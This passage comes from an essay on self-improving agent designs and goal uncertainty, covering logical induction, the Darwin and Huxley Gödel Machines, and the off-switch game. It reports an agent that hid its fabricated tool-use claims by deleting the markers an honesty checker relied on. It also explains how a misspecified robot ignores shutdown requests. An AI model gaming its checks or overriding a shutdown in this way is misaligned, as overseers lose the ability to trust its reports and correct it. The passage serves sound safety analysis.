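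An inconsistent theory causes a different failure, because every sequence of prices then meets the criterion, including one that prices every statement at 50 cents. Once the list contains a contradiction, no assignment of true and false to statements is consistent with it. Under Garrabrant and colleagues' definition, traders then have no further possible gains or losses, so none can exploit the market. Their theorems about good behaviour assume that the theory is consistent.

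The designer can avoid part of the problem by keeping doubtful claims out of the theory. In the overflow example, the Gödel machine had an axiom that register i holds 16 bits. Suppose a designer uses PA as the theory and treats the claim about the register as a hypothesis with a probability of 99%. The machine then adds 1 to 255 and reads 0. If the reading would be 0 with a probability of only 0.1% on a 16-bit register and 99.9% on an 8-bit one, the probability of the hypothesis falls to about 9%:

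0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

If the same claim had been an axiom, its probability would have stayed at 1. A logical inductor supports this kind of learning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it never settles on a probability of 0 or 1 for a statement that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Conditioning it on such a statement gives a logical inductor for the theory with that statement added.

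Logical induction therefore reduces what the designer must place beyond doubt, perhaps to PA alone. It doesn't supply a goal. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, uses its resources inefficiently and may take very long to reach good prices. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also leave open whether its prices are sensible when they are conditional on something the theory rules out. An agent needs such prices to be sensible when it considers an action that it can prove it won't take. Demski reports that Troll Bridge can also mislead an agent based on logical induction, which is a reason to doubt that they are.

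### The Darwin Gödel Machine: testing instead of proving

Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. Like Schmidhuber's original design, it rewrites its own code, but it uses tests instead of proofs to decide whether to adopt a rewrite. It begins with a coding agent built around a language model. The agent changes the code around the model, such as its file-editing tools and the order of its steps, but leaves the model unchanged.

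The process repeats four steps:

1. Choose an agent from an archive of earlier versions, giving preference to those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Let this agent examine records of its failures and change its own code.
3. Test the new version on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent.

Zhang and colleagues reported that the first version solved 20% of the tasks they used from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and the best version solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

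This design needs no axioms about the hardware. A version with the faulty copying loop from the overflow example would fail its tests, and its parent would still be in the archive. The archive and the testing program are outside the code the agent edits, so a rewrite can't remove them as it could remove the backup routine in the Gödel machine.

The score takes the place of the value formula, and it can fail in the same way. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't. An agent might, for example, print a made-up log of successful software tests. They detected such claims with special markers in the agent's output and rewarded versions that their checker found honest. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, so the checker found no false claims even though the agent hadn't solved the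 problem.

The researchers wanted an agent that doesn't invent tool results, but their test measured only whether the checker found signs of invented results. The array program that wrote the numbers 1 to n similarly met the condition being checked without doing what was intended. A person noticed the agent's problem because the archive recorded each change to the code. This is an advantage over AIXItl, which doesn't keep its proofs after set-up. But someone still had to read the record, and the high score gave them no reason to do so.

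Tests are also weaker than proofs in one respect, because a benchmark covers only the tasks in it, while a sound proof of VA(p) covers every possible history. A version that handles every task correctly may still delete a user's files in a situation the benchmark doesn't include.

Later in 2025, Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They found that a version's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so they ranked each version by the results of its whole line of descendants. This restores part of the original target theorem, which also counts the benefits of later rewrites. But the new ranking adds up scores from the same kind of tests, so if a test rewards the wrong behaviour, the ranking would favour an entire line that exploits it.

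### Leaving the agent uncertain about its goal

All four designs keep a fixed measure of success, which the designer must write down correctly. Stuart Russell and others have proposed that the agent should instead be uncertain about what people value and learn it from their behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this idea in a simple game where a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

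Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% probability of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% probability of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of −2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the person knows which case applies and allows only the good one, asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore leaves the decision to the person without having to be told to obey.

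This is an improvement on a fixed formula. The parcel robot could get its reward by keeping two bits at 1, so it had no reason to consider a person's opinion of that plan. If it had treated the bits only as evidence of what the person wanted, it could have learned that the parcels mattered when the person objected.

But the designer still has to write down the possible goals, their probabilities, and a rule that connects the person's behaviour with the goals. If the designer lists only goals under which the action is worth 10 or 2, asking a perfectly reliable person is worth no more than acting. If the person has a 5% chance of refusing by mistake, asking is worth 5% less than acting, so the robot acts without permission. It interprets any objection as a mistake, because none of the listed goals makes the action bad.

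Ryan Carey made this objection with several examples in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. A longer list of goals makes such an omission less likely, but it doesn't settle how the robot should interpret the person's behaviour. When someone stops the robot, they may dislike what it is doing or may have misunderstood it. The robot's rule assigns probabilities to these explanations, and if the rule is wrong, more observations can make the robot confident of the wrong goal and leave it little reason to ask.
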